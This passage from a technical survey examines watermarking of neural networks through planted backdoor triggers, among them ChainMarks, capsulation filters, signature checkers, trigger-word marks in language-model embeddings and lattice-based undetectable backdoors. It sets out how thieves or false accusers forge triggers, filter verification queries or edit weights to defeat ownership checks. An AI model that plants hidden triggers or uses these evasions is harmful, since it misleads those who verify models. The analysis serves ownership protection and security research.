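Joint hashing doesn't prevent a thief from planting a second set of triggers, because the thief can choose 40 pictures, compute their labels correctly and train the stolen network on them. The judge still needs dates to decide between the two sets. Kallas and Furon leave this attack to future work.

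### ChainMarks and its threshold

In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) return to a chain of noise images. The owner hashes a secret seed to get an image-sized block of noise, hashes that block to get the next one, and so on. The labels come from what they call the owner's digital signature, such as a hash of the owner's name. For CIFAR-10, the owner writes the signature as a decimal number and uses its digits as labels, so a number beginning with 407 gives 4, 0 and 7 as the first three labels. A hash of a name isn't a signature in the cryptographic sense, because anybody can compute it without a private key.

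Networks respond to noise very unevenly. When Choi and colleagues sent ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one class received 99.6% of them and five classes received none. On CIFAR-100, 49 of the 100 classes received none. To allow for this, they estimate the probabilities in two phases of random trials, a technique known as the Monte Carlo method:

1. They count how often each class comes up in the ten million trials.
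2. They send more random inputs until one of the missing classes comes up, and repeat this 50 times. For CIFAR-100 it took 11.5 million extra inputs on average, so the 49 missing classes together have a probability of about 1 in 11.5 million.

They use these probabilities to calculate how many labels a random seed would match. For CIFAR-10 and 100 triggers, the chance of at least 11 matches is 16%, falling to 0.15% for 12 matches and 2.5 × 10⁻¹² for 14. They conclude that 14 matches out of 100 are enough to prove ownership.

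This threshold is far too low because the calculation covers only one label string. Suppose the network answers "frog" to nearly all noise. The number of matches is then almost equal to the number of times "frog" occurs in the label string. If it occurs ten times, the network scores about 10 and practically never reaches 14. But hashing another name gives a different label string, and any given class occurs at least 14 times in about 12% of all label strings. Roughly one claimant in eight would therefore pass against an innocent network of this kind. Someone who tries different names or spellings needs about eight attempts, whatever the seed.

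The usual binomial formula, which treats the labels as random, requires 29 matches for a probability below 10⁻⁷. Zhu's protocol avoids the problem because each new chain also has new random labels. Choi and colleagues mention a much stricter rule, at about 32 bits, under which the owner reveals 20 triggers and needs 14 matches.

In tests, ChainMarks resisted the search for noise that Fan and colleagues had used, while the scheme by Adi and colleagues and three designs by Molloy and colleagues all failed. ChainMarks resisted because its rules require the pictures to form a chain, and pictures from such a search don't. The tests didn't include a search through names.

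ChainMarks also withstood 15 of 16 removal attacks on both CIFAR collections. The exception was transfer learning, which defeated all five schemes. In this attack, the thief builds the copy on a network trained for another task. However, the comparison between schemes partly reflects the threshold for proving ownership. After the attacks, the average success rate of ChainMarks' triggers was 67% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100, slightly lower than the 69% and 37% for Adi and colleagues' scheme. At the 0.01 level Choi and colleagues used for this test, 12 matches out of 100 are enough on CIFAR-10, only two more than expected by chance.

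### Filtering out the triggers

Choi and colleagues argue that noise triggers survive further training because they are so unlike photographs, but this difference also lets a thief recognise them. *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022) describes a thief who offers the stolen network as a remote service and puts a filter in front of it. The service returns a made-up label for any input that looks like a trigger and passes the rest to the network. The thief doesn't have to change the network, and ordinary customers notice almost nothing because they don't send noise.

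To measure this risk, Li, Wang and Zhu trained simple classifiers to distinguish triggers from ordinary queries. Let A be the probability that the best classifier rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture. Their score is 2(1 − A), which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. With 500 examples of each kind, the score was 0.00 for noise and for stamped patterns, 0.06 for faint alterations, and 0.08 for the extreme pixel values of Li, Wenger and colleagues. These scores are upper limits, because a better classifier could lower them. The four input attacks in the ChainMarks experiments blurred, compressed or otherwise altered the pictures, but none rejected noise.

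Li, Wang and Zhu use ordinary training images as triggers, which gave a score of 0.99. They call this a reverse backdoor because the owner starts with the pictures and hashes them into codes, instead of computing the pictures from a code. The owner then puts the pictures in a secret order. Each picture's label depends on its own code and, through a running hash, on the owner's identity key and all earlier pictures. The owner also hashes the codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single value remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The owner publishes the final value and the identity key as dated evidence.

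During the test, the owner submits the pictures in random order and reveals the correct order only afterwards, so the suspect can't work out which label a picture should receive, even with full knowledge of the method.

Li, Wang and Zhu prove that the chance of a false claim shrinks exponentially as the number of triggers grows. Their proof assumes that each label matches independently with a probability of 1/c, but a forger can make every label match. No label depends on later pictures, so the forger can flip bits in the first picture until its label fits, then move on to the second without losing the first match, and so on. This takes about as much work as at level 1 of ROSE. A thief who does this has a later date than the owner, but a false accuser can prepare transferable examples in the same way and publish the final value before the victim trains a model. The order in which the owner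 hashes the pictures therefore determines whether a forger needs about ten attempts per picture or 2^R attempts for the whole set.

Li, Wang and Zhu also found a way to defeat date-based ownership claims that hashing can't prevent. Alice publishes evidence for a trigger set without training any model. Later, Carol registers and releases a marked network, and Bob steals it. Bob's service uses a filter to detect Alice's pictures and return the labels her evidence prescribes. If Carol accuses Bob, Alice can claim the service as hers, because her evidence has the earlier date. A judge would find the filter by inspecting the service, but not through black-box access alone.

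### Each hearing uses up some of the secret

Looking like ordinary photographs no longer protects triggers once the suspect has seen them, because the suspect can keep a list of the pictures and block them. In ROSE, every label depends on the whole set of triggers, so the owner can't reveal a few and save the rest for the next dispute.

Hash chains let the owner reveal fewer triggers at a time. In ChainMarks, the owner reveals the noise images in reverse order, starting with the last in the chain. Anyone who sees the last 20 images can check that each follows from the one before it, but can't compute the earlier images because the hash function is one-way. An owner with 100 triggers could therefore use 20 at each of five hearings. But the suspect would learn at the first hearing that the triggers are noise, and could then filter out the rest.

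### A signature checker beside the network

Hashes restrict what a forger can present, but the network still has to memorise the triggers. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate program that checks signatures. The owner signs each trigger image with a private key. If the model receives an image with a valid signature, the program replaces the classifier's answer with a label derived from a keyed hash of the image; otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

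When tested on 100 trigger pictures of handwritten digits with valid signatures, the marked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models gave the expected label every time. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model gave the expected label for 14% of the pictures and the ImageNet model for none. Both models were as accurate as before because they had not been retrained.

Ngo and colleagues prove that someone who can only query the model can't detect the mark without the secret key, and that changing the classifier can't weaken the mark. But the second proof holds only if the checking program stays in place, and a thief who has the model file can delete that program or replace it with one that accepts the thief's own signatures. As Ngo and colleagues acknowledge, a thief who has only queried the original can train a copy on its answers, and the copy won't contain the program.

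The design works well against false accusers because an honest developer's model has no checker for the accuser's signatures. The judge can send the model every image once with a valid signature and once without, and the model would give the same answer to a transferable example both times.

### Trigger words for language models

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Two schemes from 2026 use hashes and signatures to decide which embeddings to change.

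*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) protects models for medicine, finance and law. The owner signs a text made up of an identity, a private secret and a counter, then hashes the signature and uses the hash to select a rare word. The owner chooses eight rare words this way and pairs each with a common technical term. If "lodging" is paired with "patient", the owner overwrites the embedding of "lodging" with a scaled and slightly noisy copy of the one for "patient". The model then treats the two words as near-synonyms, so swapping one for the other in a sentence should hardly change its output. Marking a model takes about 11 seconds.

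For tasks such as classification, the score is (b − a)/b, where a is the number of test sentences whose answer changes when "lodging" replaces "patient", and b is the number for which "lodging" and a control word give different answers. The control word resembles "lodging" in meaning or form, as "residence" does, but the owner hasn't paired it with a technical term. On the seven such tasks, marked models scored 80% to 94%. On unmarked models, 0% to 18% of the sentences gave a false positive.

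The signature determines the rare words, but the claimant picks the common terms, the control words and the sentences. For each rare word, a thief who holds the model can search for a term and ten sentences where swapping in the rare word makes no difference but swapping in the control word does. The unmarked models produced false positives on some tasks even without such a search. Cheng and colleagues require the owner to fix the sentences before querying the suspect service, but this doesn't restrict a thief who has already tested them on a private copy. The thief can also plant a second set of words in another 11 seconds.

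*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses signatures to find out who leaked a model. Several organisations, called clients, train a language model together without sharing their data, and a central server sends each of them a copy. Each client signs a message, and a hash of the signature selects one word from the vocabulary as that client's trigger. The server trains a single embedding that makes the model give a fixed response, and assigns it to a different trigger word in each client's copy. If a model leaks, the server tries every client's trigger word to see which one produces the response. In tests with ten clients, the right word did so in 95% to 100% of queries.

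A single word identifies a person only weakly. The language model BERT has about 30,500 entries in its vocabulary, so someone who wants a particular word can get it by signing about 30,500 messages. Zhao and colleagues assume that the server is honest. A dishonest server knows every client's word and could leak a client's copy to frame that client.

### Datasets with one pattern and one label

Except for ROSE, these schemes require the owner to control the training or the finished model. A dataset owner controls neither, and usually marks the data with one pattern and one target label, such as a cross on pictures labeled "truck". This kind of marking is incompatible with joint hashing, which prescribes a separate label for each picture.

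The owner could instead derive the pattern and the target label from a signature, as Li, Wenger and colleagues did. The judge would then reject a texture from FW-Gen, because no signature produces it. But the accused company could sign many texts until one produced a pattern that worked on its own model, as a thief could against that scheme. If one pattern in 10,000 worked well enough, the company would need about 10,000 signatures, and trying each pattern on ten pictures would take 100,000 model evaluations. The random marks that Li, Wenger and colleagues tested on unmarked models all failed. But the accused company's model already has a backdoor, so it may respond to a wider range of patterns, as the network of Qiao and colleagues did.

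ROSE may suit datasets better. Kallas and Furon marked their CIFAR-10 networks by relabelling up to 128 of about 40,000 training images and then training as usual. They could then recover about 90% of the 128 labels. A dataset owner could publish images relabelled this way, and an accused company would need the full 2^R search to find a rival set. It is uncertain how well this would work when strangers do the training, since they might train for fewer than the 200 passes that Kallas and Furon used, or remove images whose labels are obviously wrong.

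### A proof of who trained a model

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger result for a restricted class of networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026). Their backdoor is a secret change to the input that leaves the output almost the same, rather than a trigger that produces a target label.

The first layer of such a network multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed random matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. For some lists z of whole numbers, the product Az is almost zero. For example, if A has the single row (3.1, −2.0, 5.2), then z = (2, 3, 0) gives 0.2. In a large matrix, finding a z that gives an extremely small result is as hard as solving the lattice problems behind recent encryption standards. The trainer avoids this search by choosing z first and then drawing a matrix to suit it. To prove who trained the network, the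 trainer reveals z. The judge sends the network an input of all zeros and then z, and checks that the outputs are almost identical.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even someone who sees every parameter has almost no chance of finding an acceptable z in a realistic amount of time. Marked and honestly trained networks are also nearly indistinguishable, with a statistical distance of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the same assumptions, a false accuser can't find an acceptable z for an honestly trained network of this type either.

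Once the trainer has revealed z, anyone can present it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to keep z hidden.

The first layer must stay fixed during training, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Ordinary classifiers don't meet the last condition, since they may give nearly the same probabilities for any two photographs of ships. The test takes two queries, but the judge has to inspect the network to know that the conditions hold.

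The theorem covers the network exactly as its trainer released it. A thief who can edit the file could choose another list z′ and replace the matrix with

A′ = A − (Az′)z′ᵀ / ‖z′‖²,

which makes A′z′ exactly zero. The edit affects only one of the n directions in the input, so the network would probably remain about as accurate. The thief could then pass the judge's test on the edited copy, while the trainer's own z might no longer work there. To win the dispute, the trainer would need a dated record of the original matrix.
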